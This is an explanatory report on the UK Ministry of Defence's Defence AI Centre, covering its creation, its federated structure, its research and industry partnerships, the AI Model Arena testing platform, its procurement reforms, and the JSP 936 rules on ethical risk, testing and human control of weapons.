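# The UK Defence Artificial Intelligence Centre: origins, role and reorganisation

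## What is the Defence AI Centre, and why was it created?

The Defence Artificial Intelligence Centre (DAIC), usually called the Defence AI Centre, is the central team in the UK Ministry of Defence (MOD) that helps the armed forces, and the civilian organisations that support them, to adopt artificial intelligence. It began work in 2022. The MOD defines AI broadly, as any technology that lets a machine do tasks that normally need human or biological intelligence, especially where the machine learns the task from data. This includes software for managing personnel and software that steers an uncrewed boat. The Centre runs some AI projects itself and supports many more in other parts of defence. It is separate from the Defence Centre for AI Research, a venture of government scientists and the Alan Turing Institute.

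Several of the large organisations that make up the MOD recur in the Centre's history. Head office sets policy and decides what capabilities the forces should have. The three services are the Royal Navy, the British Army and the Royal Air Force. Strategic Command, which the government renamed Cyber and Specialist Operations Command in 2025, ran what the services share. General Sir Jim Hockenhull (2023), then its commander, listed intelligence, cyber, special forces, medical services and the overseas bases among its parts in *Gen Jim Hockenhull DSEI 2023 Keynote*. Another part was Defence Digital, which looks after the MOD's computing and communications. The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) is the MOD's research agency, and Defence Equipment and Support buys and maintains equipment.

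### From concept note to working centre

In 2018 the MOD published Joint Concept Note 1/18, *Human-Machine Teaming*, a paper on how the forces might combine people with robots and AI. It stressed that human judgement would still be needed, and four years later the MOD made human-machine teaming its default approach to AI. The same year it created the Defence AI and Autonomy Unit (DAU), a policy team in head office, to help the department adopt these technologies. Neither step produced an organisation that could build or share software.

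The government first publicly promised a centre on 19 November 2020, when the prime minister, Boris Johnson, told the Commons that it would set up "a new centre dedicated to Artificial Intelligence" (Johnson, 2020, *PM statement to the House on the Integrated Review*). He mentioned it in part of one sentence, between £1.5 billion of extra military research money and a new RAF Space Command.

Few details followed. Trevor Taylor, a research fellow at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defence think tank, wrote in *Unpacking the UK’s Newly Announced Centre on Artificial Intelligence* that the plan did not yet give the Centre a clear role. He could not tell whether Downing Street or the MOD had pushed for it, or where in government it would sit. He suggested five jobs for it, drawing largely on the American Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, which dated from 2018: teaching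 people what AI can and cannot do, improving data, issuing common standards and tools, running the computing infrastructure, and leading the debate on ethics. The Centre did take on education, standards and tools. Ethics policy went to the DAU, and infrastructure and much of the work on data went to Defence Digital more broadly.

By March 2021, it was clear that the centre would sit within Strategic Command. General Sir Patrick Sanders, who then led the command, committed it in *Regaining the initiative* to delivering the prime minister's AI centre. Later that month, the UK government published its Integrated Review, *Global Britain in a Competitive Age* (2021), which covered security, defence, development and foreign policy. In the companion paper for the armed forces, the Defence Command Paper, the government announced a "Defence Centre for Artificial Intelligence" and argued that the speed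 and quality of AI might decide future wars. The centre's work would range from managing data and building common toolkits to testing new capabilities and delivering them at scale. In a notice of 23 March, *The Defence Command Paper sets out the future for our armed forces*, Strategic Command said it would deliver the centre through Defence Digital, as part of a wider "digital foundry" for software.

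Sanders gave the fullest early argument for such a body at a RUSI conference on 26 May 2021. According to The Stack, he said human operators could not defend against drone swarms or AI-enabled cyber attacks without AI of their own. He also complained that coordination between the services was "more of an afterthought than a reflex" and that they still managed scarce technical talent separately. He promised the centre within the year.

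Two further plans from 2021 covered the infrastructure and data that AI would need. The Digital Strategy for Defence set out a "Digital Backbone" of shared networks, cloud computing and common standards, so that data could pass between sensors, commanders and weapons. The Data Strategy for Defence dealt with the data, which different parts of the MOD held in separate stores and incompatible formats. The Centre depended on both strategies, because a model trained in one part of defence is of little use to another part that cannot reach the data or run the software.

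The Centre missed Sanders's date by some months. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, published on 15 June 2022, it reached initial operating capability that April. This is the point at which a new military organisation can start useful work before it is at full strength. However, a later chapter of the strategy still lists that milestone among the tasks ahead. In July, Defence Digital's blog post *The Defence AI Centre* announced that the Centre was operational.

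This sequence explains why published accounts disagree about the age of the Defence Artificial Intelligence Centre. On its official page, the Centre dates its establishment to the Integrated Review of 2021 and its first operations to 2022. Both dates are sound if "established" means that ministers had made it government policy, but the Centre was announced before either date. The Stack's 2022 report on the opening traced the first public discussion of the Centre to Sanders's speech, but Johnson had spoken about it six months before Sanders.

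### The problem the MOD wanted to solve

The 2022 strategy remains the best statement of why the MOD thought it needed a central team. It said that rivals were investing heavily in military AI, and that faster weapons and cyber attacks would leave commanders less time to decide, sometimes so little that only a machine could respond. It also said that companies had become major sources of innovation and that defence had to compete with them for specialists.

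The Ministry of Defence (MOD) also admitted that its internal systems had often failed to keep pace with the private sector's. Staff kept data in isolated stores, curated it badly and sometimes threw it away. The department risked a severe shortage of AI skills, and its buying procedures put off small companies. Testing was difficult because engineers often cannot explain how an AI system reached a decision. Defence already had more than 200 AI-related research and development programmes under way, but the MOD argued that these were not yet leading to adoption at the necessary speed and scale.

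The MOD drew four objectives from this. It would make itself "AI ready", meaning it would have the skills, policies, data and computing that AI requires. It would also adopt AI quickly and widely, strengthen the British companies and universities that supply AI for defence and security, and try to shape the technology's development abroad in line with democratic values. For adoption, it separated "AI Now", mature techniques that need little or no change for military use, from "AI Next", research that might yield new weapons or ways of operating. AI Now could spread through local teams, but AI Next carried more technical and policy risk, so the MOD expected central bodies, at first mainly its science programme, to lead it.

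The Ministry of Defence also named four outcomes it expected from AI. It did not link its case studies to these outcomes, but the links are easy to see.

- **Decision advantage** means faster and better-informed choices. In May 2021, on an exercise in Estonia called Spring Storm, soldiers of the 20th Armoured Infantry Brigade tried a machine-learning tool that processed data on terrain and surroundings to help plan operations. The MOD reported a significant saving in planning time and results as good as the human team's or better, though without figures.
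- **Efficiency** means more output and more available equipment through automation. The MOD's logistics organisation had tested sensors that track items along the supply chain. Software to spot when an item was about to fail or perish was still only a plan.
- **New capabilities** are novel ways to operate, including ways that keep people out of danger. Under Project Wilton, a £25 million agreement with industry, the Royal Navy was trying out three autonomous boats that hunt for sea mines. One controller sets the objective, and the boats replan together as they find new threats.
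- **Empowering the whole force** means relieving people of routine work. In a programme called KILPECK, intelligence analysts use ready-made code to collate large datasets, which leaves them more time for judging what the material means.

These projects had begun separately in an army brigade, the logistics organisation, the navy and the intelligence staff. Each had its own users and technical problems. The MOD wanted the Centre to let such teams share solutions to the problems they had in common, instead of each solving them from scratch.

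### Champion, enable, innovate

The MOD gave the Centre three tasks, which it sums up in three verbs.

The Centre *champions* AI by explaining to senior leaders how it might help them, bringing project teams together and speaking to industry. In May 2022, for instance, it gathered teams from across defence to compare what they had learned and present work on uncrewed ground vehicles, language processing and drones that navigate more covertly. More than 100 technology companies attended its first industry day on 6 March 2023 (Defence Online, 2023). The strategy also called for an "AI Concept Playbook", a regularly updated guide to the applications the MOD considered most promising.

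The Centre was to *enable* AI teams by supplying things that all of them need but few can build alone. With the rest of the digital foundry, it was to provide reliable sources of data and software environments in which engineers can build, test and release models. It might also manage artificial datasets that resemble real data too sensitive to share with companies. It was also to write a practitioner's handbook of good practice and a technical strategy that set the standards, tools and assurance requirements for AI projects.

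The Centre's task also included developing people's AI skills and careers, but progress on this was slow. The strategy promised a Head of AI Profession within the Centre, who would set skills standards and design careers. When an MP asked in April 2024 whether the MOD had appointed one, the minister replied that the Centre was bringing in a "Capability Lead, AI Talent and Skills" (Parallel Parliament, *Defence*, 2024). That official, whose title was narrower, started in June 2024, two years after the strategy, according to a later answer in Streetguide's *Parliamentary Written Question* (2024).

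To *innovate* is to run projects directly. The MOD intended the Centre to be its delivery agent for AI problems that were strategic or involved several services. It was to build prototypes, test whether they were useful, drop the failures early and expand the successes. Individual commands and equipment programmes would be responsible for most AI delivery, and the Centre would initially focus on getting more out of existing projects.

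### A federation of three organisations

The MOD drew the Centre's core team from three existing organisations rather than creating a new agency with its own workforce. These were Defence Digital, through its foundry; Dstl; and the Future Capability Group of Defence Equipment and Support (DE&S), the procurement agency. The group explores new equipment ideas, and DE&S describes it as being at the heart of the federation.

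The Centre's design follows the stages of an AI project. Dstl's scientists lead early research, Defence Digital has the networks and computing on which a finished tool must run, and the procurement staff know how to examine a new capability before the forces commit to it. Projects often stall between these stages, and a shared team is more likely to anticipate this. It was also quicker to assemble than a new agency would have been. However, staff from the three parent bodies bring different priorities and reporting lines. In 2024 the Centre sought outside help with managing its portfolio. In a Ministry of Defence (MOD) request for information, *Defence AI Centre Critical Enabling Support*, it asked suppliers how they would reconcile the MOD's fixed, sequential planning cycle with the short, repeated cycles of AI development.

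In April 2025 Lord Coaker, a defence minister, still described the Centre as a partnership of the same three organisations, in an answer printed in Parallel Parliament's *Defence* (2025). He said the department had more than 400 AI-related projects and programmes. Reforms later that year led to the Centre's move into the National Armaments Director Group, which had become responsible for procurement, science and digital work.

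Two heads of the Centre are on public record. Air Commodore David Rowland was its chief when it opened in 2022. Commodore Rachel Singleton was head by September 2025, when DSEI, a London defence exhibition, listed her as a speaker under that title in *Commodore Rachel Singleton MBE*. According to Defence IQ's *Commodore Rachel Singleton MBE*, she was a software engineer in telecommunications before joining the Royal Navy, and later spent two years leading on AI at the British Defence Staff in Washington.

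Neither the 2022 strategy nor the Centre's official page gives its budget or staff numbers. A recruitment notice, CTP's *Introducing the Defence AI Centre* (2022), does show that the Centre had political attention, since it was among the prime minister's top 200 national programmes and reported progress every month. The sums that ministers and witnesses cite cover much more than the Centre. The £6.6 billion in the Command Paper was for all defence research and development over four years. Written evidence to the UK Parliament put investment in the MOD's digital plans at £1.6 billion, covering skills, data access and networks, and noted that the department's equipment plan for 2022 to 2032 never mentioned AI by name. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the Centre had the resources to support several hundred projects or only a handful.

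### Who is in charge of AI?

The Ministry of Defence wrote in 2022 that "there is no single overall owner for AI in Defence." Head office sets the direction, each service and business unit pursues the AI it needs, and Strategic Command was responsible for making the results work together in operations. The DAU and the DAIC jointly keep this work coherent. The DAU writes policy on matters such as ethics and acceptable risk on behalf of the second permanent secretary, one of the department's most senior civil servants. This includes the "Ambitious, safe, responsible" policy published with the strategy. The DAIC is the focal point for research, development and technical questions.

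There is a good case for this, because AI is useful for so many different jobs that no central office could know them all. A naval engineer knows better than an official in London which faults on a ship are worth predicting. In 2020, Taylor similarly expected AI to reach defence mostly through separate efforts from below, with a central body to encourage and coordinate them. Keeping policy separate from delivery also helps, because the people under pressure to finish a project do not set the limits on its risk.

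The Centre's weakness was that it had to coordinate AI work without clear power to direct it. The MOD called it the "technical coherence authority" but left most projects and their funding with the commands, and left the existing safety and security authorities broadly unchanged. A service that preferred its own tools could use them unless someone more senior intervened. The trade body techUK told the Commons Defence Committee, whose report appeared after the 2024 change of government, that the services had their own AI centres and that it was unclear whether the DAIC could require them to do anything. James Black of the research institute RAND Europe told the committee that the navy, army and air force sometimes tackled similar problems separately. Sanders had described much the same habit in 2021, before the Centre existed.

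## What does the Centre do with scientists, the armed services and industry?

The Centre does most of its work with others. It cannot order an armed service to adopt a tool, so its influence depends on what it offers: research that a single project could not pay for, guidance, contacts with companies and, since 2026, a common way to test those companies' products.

### Dstl and the Alan Turing Institute

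The Defence Artificial Intelligence Centre draws its scientists from Dstl's Cyber Information System Division. Dstl's work ranges from early research on how people and machines interact to tools that crews try at sea. During a NATO exercise in UK waters in 2021, before the Centre existed, Dstl and its industry partners put AI into the command spaces of a Type 45 destroyer. According to Dstl's *AI and data science*, this was the first time Royal Navy crews had used AI on board ship.

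Dstl turned to universities for longer-term problems. On 14 July 2022 Dstl and the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for AI and data science, launched the AI Research Centre for Defence (ARC-D), originally called the Defence Centre for AI Research. The MOD's chief scientific adviser funded it. According to Dstl's *Launching the AI Research Centre for Defence* (2022), the partners expected the centre to create at least five to eight academic posts, starting that September.

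ARC-D's agenda covered problems common to many military projects. One was learning from few examples, because an AI system often needs many labelled images and the forces may have only a handful of a new enemy vehicle. Researchers would also study where AI models break down, how to manage several sensors at once, how AI might help in war games, how to design it around its users, and the ethics of using it. In June Dstl had launched a companion, the Defence Data Research Centre, in which the University of Exeter leads a consortium working on the data that military AI needs. The Defence Data Research Centre lists the DAIC among the consortium's supporters.

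Later accounts call the Turing's centre the Defence AI Research Centre, or DARe. Richard Walters, a data scientist there, leads AiTASHA, a project to help intelligence analysts decide what to look at first. Analysts have more data than they can read, and the University of Warwick, a partner in the project, points out that gathering more may take time or put someone at risk. The software would recommend which existing data a person should review and which new data would be most useful to collect. *Partnering with the EPSRC funds vital defence research* gives the budget as £1.25 million over two years.

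The institute has since moved much closer to defence, partly under pressure. In 2025 its employees alleged that the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, had threatened to withdraw its funding if it did not focus more on defence research. That August it agreed to "step up" the work, according to Times Higher Education's *Turing to ‘step up’ defence work after government pressure* (2025). UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the public research funder, published the results of an independent review in *Review to help shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute*. The reviewers wanted the institute to have a single mission centred on national resilience, security and defence, and judged its value for money "not yet satisfactory". UKRI asked for a plan by September 2026. At the end of November a review found the institute on the right trajectory, according to Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing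 Institute making progress on ‘value for money’* (2026).

In April 2026 the Turing also opened a new defence centre, AI for Data-Driven Advantage (AIDA). The Alan Turing Institute (2026) advertised in July for a deputy lead with experience of research that informs policy at bodies such as the DAIC and NATO. It did not mention the 2022 centre, ARC-D, in the advertisement, so it is unclear whether AIDA replaced ARC-D or works beside it. This matters to the DAIC because ARC-D was meant to solve technical problems, while the advertised work is more about policy and implementation.

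### What the armed services do for themselves

In October 2023, the British Army set out its own approach to AI, with an Army AI Centre, an implementation plan and a list of candidate projects (British Army, 2023). It aimed to be "AI-ready" by April 2024. Eighteen months after that deadline, officials still described responsible AI across the whole department as "at a formative stage" in the Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025).

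The Royal Navy has sometimes been ahead of the Centre. It carried out the MOD's first side-by-side comparison of AI models from several suppliers, with Advai, a British AI testing company, and a Home Office unit. The DAIC later drew on that experience to build its own testing platform. The RAF, like the other two services, has named a senior officer to answer for its responsible use of AI, but it leads none of the projects described below.

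The armed services mostly take guidance from the Centre. The DAIC maintains an AI Assurance Framework, a set of templates and questions that help a team show how far a system can be trusted. Some defence organisations adapt it to their own equipment, and the Ministry of Defence reported that this makes it easier for teams to design safeguards in from the start. A minority of organisations were not using AI and planned to adopt the Centre's guidance when they did. A few had their own AI centres, which act as a single point of entry. The Centre also runs communities of interest through which these organisations can pass on new rules and training.

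Local versions of governance suit services whose equipment differs widely, and the Army wanted to keep governance from becoming "overly bureaucratic". But these versions could diverge, so that evidence which satisfies one service is of little use to another. The MOD expects more systems to pass from research and procurement teams to the commands that will operate them, and some organisations are setting up groups to maintain oversight through that handover.

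### Trials, pilots and tools in use

The Ministry of Defence's *The Defence AI Playbook*, published in January 2024, is a guide of the kind the MOD's 2022 strategy had called for. Its clearest example of the Centre's own involvement is a project on satellite images. Trained analysts must search large numbers of these images for objects of interest and signs of change. The Centre was working with partners on software that detects objects and puts the most promising images first. An analyst still interprets each image, and the system can also produce labelled examples for training later versions. The difficulty was that developers may lack modern tools on the classified or older systems that hold the data, and may have to build the software elsewhere without any real data. The MOD described the project as under way and gave no date for its entry into service.

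The other main cases show how varied the obstacles are.

| Use | What the software does | Obstacle the MOD named |
|---|---|---|
| Spare parts for Army vehicles | Learns from a decade of records which parts are likely to fail | Staff kept the records by hand, and quality varies |
| Surveillance sensors | Checks data quality on board, to save bandwidth | Little computing power on the platform |
| Document search | Finds links between documents that a reader might miss | Keeping public confidence |
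| Radio signals | Compares a signal with labelled examples and estimates its source | Hundreds of separate IT systems |
| Operational planning | Checks terrain and weather against vehicles and routes | Matching data from many sources |
| Large language models | Gives staff a secure route to models in the cloud | Poorly understood risks |
| Resupply by ground robot | Finds a safe path to a destination that the operator sets | Proving safety in hostile, unfamiliar places |

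The MOD described each case as "under development or use", without distinguishing between the two. Language models were available as a pilot. Companies were still building the navigation for resupply robots, although the Army had tested such machines. The MOD had created a tool for radio signals but did not say how many analysts relied on it.

A helicopter maintenance tool called Motherlode came closer to routine use. It was designed to help engineers in the Royal Navy's Fleet Air Arm predict faults before they grounded an aircraft. It analyses past records, taking account of the particular aircraft and its flying conditions. Chuter (2023), in *Britain unveils details on AI defense programs*, reported the MOD as saying that once-lengthy problem-solving now took seconds. The MOD planned to extend the full tool to all Royal Navy helicopters by the end of 2023 and was considering it for the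 Foxhound patrol vehicle. This is good evidence that the tool was on its way into service, but it does not show that the rollout was completed. Chuter did not mention any role for the DAIC.

A beach landing off Hampshire in September 2023 was held only to collect data. Software that recognises boats and people needs examples of them in many conditions, and few such recordings of military landings exist. Over five days Dstl, with support from the Navy and Army, recorded about 130 people and 13 vessels with more than 50 cameras and other sensors. The participants landed as a military unit in some runs and left the boats in deliberate disorder in others, so that the data would cover a wider range of human movement. The teams gathered visual, infrared, sonar and radar data, and noted the weather, the sea state and the position of each sensor. American government laboratories and several large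 arms companies took part. According to Chuter, the exercise produced training data for future systems. It did not put a recognition system into service, and Chuter again reported no role for the Centre.

The Centre had a more direct part in work on robot dogs, for which it held a hackathon. A robot that can find a hidden explosive device spares a person from looking for it. In February 2025 Defence Online reported a live trial in which robots, including robot dogs, detected and defused bomb threats. The trial was successful, but it does not show that bomb disposal units now use the robots.

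Trials under AUKUS, the security pact between Australia, the UK and the US, test whether the allies' AI systems can work together. The Centre lists real-time AI trials with the two partners among its news. Rozouvan and Barton report in *UK Parliament Defence Committee says country's use of AI in defence underdeveloped* that a 2024 test using drones succeeded. The Commons Defence Committee, in its report to the UK Parliament, called the pact's technology strand a "generational opportunity" for British defence AI, referring to its potential rather than to equipment already in units.

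### Meeting suppliers

At the first industry day, in March 2023, the Centre's leaders presented upcoming contracts, including one for an "Agile Delivery Partner", and discussed how to move AI out of the laboratory. Defence Online reported that the response was positive and that many attendees were keen to see the details in action.

The Centre held its first DAIC Connect event on 27 November 2023, bringing more than 70 AI companies, most of them small or medium-sized, together with the armed services and other Ministry of Defence (MOD) teams. The MOD's *Artificial intelligence companies showcase defence capabilities at inaugural ‘DAIC Connect’ event* describes how eleven companies gave ten-minute pitches and took questions from the audience. Dina Kakaras, head of the MOD procurement team Commercial X, advised buyers to start small and accept risk.

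Attendance is a weak measure of success, since the MOD did not say how many of these firms later won contracts. A buyer also learns very little from a ten-minute pitch about how a model will behave with poor data or against an enemy trying to deceive it. The Centre's next step was to test the models themselves.

### How the AI Model Arena works

The DAIC announced the AI Model Arena on 10 November 2025. It developed the platform with Advai and the National Security Strategic Investment Fund, a government fund. Fawcett (2025), in *The AI Model Arena*, explained the process on Advai's behalf:

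1. A defence customer brings a specific need, such as detecting objects in images.
2. Advai and the customer design tests to produce the evidence that a buyer would want.
3. Suppliers submit trained models through a common software interface.
4. Every model goes through identical tests.
5. The results appear on a secure dashboard with a live leaderboard, and suppliers receive feedback.

The tests cover performance (how well the model does the task), reliability (whether it behaves consistently in normal conditions), robustness (whether it still does so at the limits of what its designers expected, such as with incomplete data) and security against deliberate attack. Fawcett distinguished this from ordinary benchmarking, in which developers can tune a model to a fixed dataset and find that it still fails in the field. A live leaderboard could encourage the same tuning if suppliers can resubmit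 freely, and preventing this depends largely on how often the testers change the data.

The platform can assess up to 100 models at once, according to the Defence AI Centre's *Launching the AI Model Arena*. The strongest can then move towards procurement, but they need fuller testing before deployment. Fawcett claimed that the Arena could evaluate up to 20 times as many models as a traditional pilot, in half the time and for less money. These are a supplier's figures, and Fawcett gave no supporting data.

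The Centre aimed to have the Arena running by March 2026, and the law firm Hogan Lovells wrote that it went live that month. On 3 September, the MOD opened a competition on it, which is firmer evidence that it is in use. The competition is for computer vision in autonomous land-warfare drones that are to operate as an AI-enabled swarm. TF RAID, a military taskforce for rapid AI delivery, sponsored it.

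The Ministry of Defence's *DDAITF/008 Computer Vision Capability* sets out a competition in three stages. From 16 September to 11 October, suppliers' models would compete at detecting military objects. Suppliers that progressed would spend the second half of October working with military users and more representative data, including feedback from live exercises. In the third stage, in early 2027, the successful suppliers would develop their models further. The MOD would judge entrants on how their models performed, not on written proposals alone. Entrants also had to register on Commercial X's list of approved suppliers.

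Testing a tool before purchase cannot settle how it will be used afterwards. Hogan Lovells' *AI in defence* gives the hypothetical example of Raven Assist, a tool that sorts sensor data for analysts. The supplier's terms forbid its use in selecting targets for lethal force or guiding such force. A contractor later connects it to another system, and its output helps determine where to send a drone. The customer replies that a human remained responsible, while the supplier objects that its tool has come too close to a lethal decision. Both positions are reasonable, and a high score in the Arena would not resolve the dispute. *AI in defence* favours technical controls, such as access permissions and audit logs, alongside clearer contracts.

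### Teaching the MOD to buy AI

The people who write those contracts need to know enough about AI to ask for the right terms. In September 2026 the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, examined whether they do in *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era*. According to CSIS, the DAIC is building a Defence AI Skills Framework around five "personas", or typical roles. CSIS still described the head of AI profession, which the MOD had promised in 2022, as a planned post.

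The Centre and Commercial X have written a course for buyers, "How to buy AI". Commercial X also runs a longer programme for commercial officers who buy experimental technology, and its first recruits joined in March 2025. CSIS considers this important early work but too small for the purchases ahead. It wants all procurement officers to have basic AI training, because suppliers increasingly build AI into products sold for other purposes. It also wants specialist training for those who handle riskier systems, and proposes adding a procurement officer to the five personas.

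The gap in contracts may be harder to close. The MOD's standard conditions cover patents, designs, software and technical documents. CSIS finds that they do not cover training data or model weights, the numbers a model learns in training that determine its behaviour. A buyer without rights to these may be unable to retrain a system or move it to another supplier. This matters more for AI than for most equipment, since a model that passed its tests can become less accurate within months as conditions change. CSIS proposes that a neutral third party hold copies of the data and weights in case a supplier fails or refuses access. It also wants contracts to fund monitoring and retraining for as long as a system is in use.

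CSIS is more favourable about the Arena, but describes it as a pilot without a permanent footing. Suppliers have no published forward plan to work towards, and the MOD has no set way to use test results to monitor a model in service. The autumn competition shows demand for the Arena but does not guarantee long-term funding.

Several reforms already address part of the criticism. Since April 2026 a fast lane for software, AI and off-the-shelf products has had a target of awarding contracts in three months. The previous average for contracts above £20 million was 6.5 years. A £900 million framework for AI decision support has 26 suppliers, half of them small or medium-sized British firms. The MOD's rules on dependable AI, JSP 936, also tell teams to consider access to data, algorithms and models when they draw up a contract. On 2 December 2026 ministers named the first two winners of a scheme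 to back British AI companies, according to the Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs* (2026).

These measures improve speed and access more than they improve contract terms. CSIS relies more on policy documents and earlier research than on named contracts that went wrong, so it is hard to judge how much harm the gap in terms does. But faster buying could widen it. Hogan Lovells warn that urgent awards can leave basic questions about a tool's use unsettled, and that procurement law often limits later changes to a contract. The DAIC can advise on what new clauses should cover, but under CSIS's proposals the MOD's commercial staff would have to draft them and put them into contracts.

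## How does the ministry check that its AI is lawful, safe and dependable?

The people who build, buy and use the MOD's AI do most of the checking. They follow five ethical principles, published in June 2022, and JSP 936, a set of binding internal rules issued in November 2024. Each team gathers evidence about its system, rates the ethical risk and takes that rating to someone senior enough to accept the risk. The DAIC supplies templates and technical advice.

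### The five principles

The principles come from the Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, safe, responsible* (2022), the policy paper that accompanied the AI strategy. They cover office software as well as weapons.

- **Human-centricity:** teams must assess how a system affects people, for good and ill, throughout its life. Those people include operators, civilians and the targets of military action.
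- **Responsibility:** identifiable people must answer for what a system does, and the team must define how humans control it.
- **Understanding:** everyone who works with a system must understand it well enough for their role, and designers must build in the means to do so.
- **Bias and harm mitigation:** those in charge must act in advance against unintended bias and harm, including harm that appears after a system learns, changes or moves to a new job.
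- **Reliability:** a system must be demonstrably reliable, robust and secure.

The principles cannot forbid harm outright, because weapons are meant to cause it. The Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (JSP 936, 2024) separates the intended military effect from wider damage, which the benefit of using AI should clearly outweigh. The MOD accepts that nobody may be able to explain an individual decision by a machine-learning system, but argues that testing can still show how well the system performs and how much risk it carries. This approach relies heavily on the quality of the tests.

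### Human control of weapons

UK policy allows AI in weapons. The MOD says it has "no intention of developing a fully autonomous weapon", and that there must be "context-appropriate human involvement" in systems that identify, select and attack targets. *Killing By Code*, by Drone Wars, a British group that campaigns against armed drones, quotes both statements and calls the second "vague to the point of meaninglessness".

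In JSP 936, the Ministry of Defence describes an autonomous system as one that can pursue a broad goal by choosing its own course of action, without depending on human oversight. It requires that human involvement over the life of such a system add up to meaningful control of its operation and effects. This wording does not require a person to approve every shot. Commanders might instead limit where a weapon can search, how long it can operate or what kinds of object it can attack.

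This flexibility is useful because a ship's crew may have only seconds to stop a salvo of missiles, and a rule requiring approval for each interception could get them killed. But it also makes the policy hard for outsiders to judge. The MOD refuses to list acceptable and unacceptable systems because it holds that compliance depends on how a system does its job, not on what the job is. It concedes that some concepts may be impossible to deliver ethically, but thinks it much more likely that a team could make a given concept comply.

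Drone Wars' *Will UK learn the dreadful lessons of the Minab school bombing* cites a Financial Times headline from summer 2026 that the UK military was considering allowing lethal strikes without human approval. Under its present wording, the MOD could defend such strikes if people had set tight limits beforehand. Its critics would reply that no person had judged the particular target.

A House of Lords committee concluded in *Proceed with Caution*, its December 2023 report on AI in weapons, that the government's aspirations had not lived up to reality. It urged the government to adopt a working definition of autonomous weapons. The government declined in its February 2024 reply, arguing that supporters of a new treaty would use any official definition as the starting point for a ban, and that meaningful human control was a better safeguard. The refusal keeps the UK's options open in negotiations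 but leaves Parliament without a fixed standard for judging new weapons.

The government has made a firmer promise on nuclear weapons, which is to maintain human political control of them at all times, whatever use it makes of AI. In 2023 it endorsed the US-led Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which is not legally binding. According to UK Parliament's *Armed Conflict* (2026), the UK co-sponsors the Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) process, a series of international summits, and co-sponsored a UN resolution on the subject.

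### From risk rating to approval

JSP 936 applies to all Ministry of Defence (MOD) staff, including researchers, buyers, trials teams and users, at every stage of a system's life. It does not cover public search engines, predictive text or common office assistants, such as Microsoft's Copilot, where the material they produce carries little risk. Suppliers must show that they are competent to deliver what they sell. In October 2025 Luke Pollard, a defence minister, confirmed in an answer published by Parallel Parliament that AI from outside the ministry must meet the same standards as the MOD's own. A team that cannot meet a requirement may depart from it, but must assess and manage the extra risk.

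Every team must seek legal advice at the start of a project and at relevant points afterwards. For a new weapon, Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions also requires the UK to determine whether international law would prohibit its use. The team separately gives the system one of five ratings for ethical risk, based on both impact and likelihood. The rating determines who must approve the system.

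| Ethical risk rating | Who approves |
|---|---|
| Critical or severe | The second permanent secretary, or ministers in exceptional cases |
| Major | A defence-wide body, such as the committee that approves investments |
| Moderate or minor | The service or organisation concerned, which may delegate the decision |

A cheap project can therefore reach ministers if its ethical risk is high enough. AI that contributes to physical force, or that is novel or contentious, receives special attention. The project team must refer it to the DAU and notify the DAIC when someone at the top of the department should own the risk.

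The rating describes residual risk, which is the risk that remains when safeguards are in place and working as intended. This is reasonable, since the safeguards are part of the system, but a team that overrates its safeguards will rate the risk too low and have them reviewed by someone less senior. An independent check could catch the mistake, but JSP 936 does not require one. The Ministry of Defence writes that large or risky projects "should" have an ethics manager and an independent assurance mechanism. Its rules use "should" for recommended practice and "must" for duties.

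### Testing and monitoring

Testing starts from a system's operational design domain, the conditions it was designed for. Developers must keep separate data for training the model, for their own tests and for a final check by a separate team. The data should reflect real conditions, but developers may include extra examples of rare objects so that the model learns to recognise them. Tests must cover the whole domain, including its limits and realistic unusual cases.

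The team must also show that the system behaves safely when it encounters something outside its domain. Depending on the job, that might mean shutting down or continuing with reduced functions. Where AI replaces a person or older software, the Ministry of Defence (MOD) allows the team to argue that the AI carries no more risk than what it replaces. If too much uncertainty remains about the evidence, the MOD must not adopt the AI.

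Once a system is in service, staff must monitor its performance and its surroundings. When developers update the model, they must test its old abilities as well as its new ones, because retraining can make a model lose abilities it had. If a system acts outside acceptable bounds, its users must take it out of service until someone at the right level has reviewed it.

The MOD asks only that monitoring happen at an "appropriate rate". This flexibility suits a rulebook that covers everything from personnel software to drones, but it makes monitoring easy for a busy unit to neglect. Models can lose accuracy within months, yet CSIS points out that the MOD still buys AI through an acquisition cycle it designed for physical platforms.

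### What the Centre adds

Project teams need to turn these rules into questions for engineers or suppliers, and the Centre's AI Assurance Framework helps them do this. Central teams have also written assurance questions for each stage of a system's life and a toolkit for assessing ethical risk.

JSP 936 requires every model for real-world use to come with information about its assumptions, dependencies, known errors and weaknesses. A model card records this information in a standard form, so that a team that inherits the model can decide whether it suits a different task. Results from the AI Model Arena could supply some of this information.

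The Centre has also published an AI Practitioner's Handbook, which covers the full life cycle of an AI system. The law firm Burges Salmon believes it gives suppliers an important indication of how the MOD expects them to design AI and prove its quality. The Centre coordinates the training that JSP 936 requires.

### Two illustrations

The two systems that follow are invented, to show how the process changes with the risk.

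Suppose a logistics team wants software to forecast how many winter jackets a depot will need. A bad forecast would waste money or leave some soldiers short, but a stock clerk could correct the order, so the team rates the ethical risk as minor. A manager in its own organisation approves the project. Developers train the model on past orders and test it on held-back orders from later years. They also test it on a sudden deployment to the Arctic, which the past orders do not cover and where the software should warn the clerk instead of guessing. The team notes this weakness on the model card, and staff compare the forecasts with actual demand every month.

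Suppose the Army wants software to search drone video, propose targets and rank them for a commander. The software would contribute to the use of physical force, and a false match could kill civilians. If the risk is still severe after safeguards, the second permanent secretary must decide, and the team must involve the DAU and notify the DAIC. Testers try the software with fog, decoys, civilian vehicles and jammed sensors, and check how it handles a type of vehicle it was not trained on. They include the people who will use the software in these tests, because the commander's response matters as much as the ranking. JSP 936 also recommends that teams identify other sources of information, so they know how far the software may influence a decision.

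Human approval of a strike offers little protection if the people giving it believe that software has already checked the intelligence. The strike on a school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026 illustrates this risk. At least 157 people died, according to Drone Wars, citing a Bloomberg News investigation. The school had once been part of a military site, but a wall had separated the two for at least nine years. Some American staff had expected Maven, their AI-enabled targeting system, to flag out-of-date intelligence.

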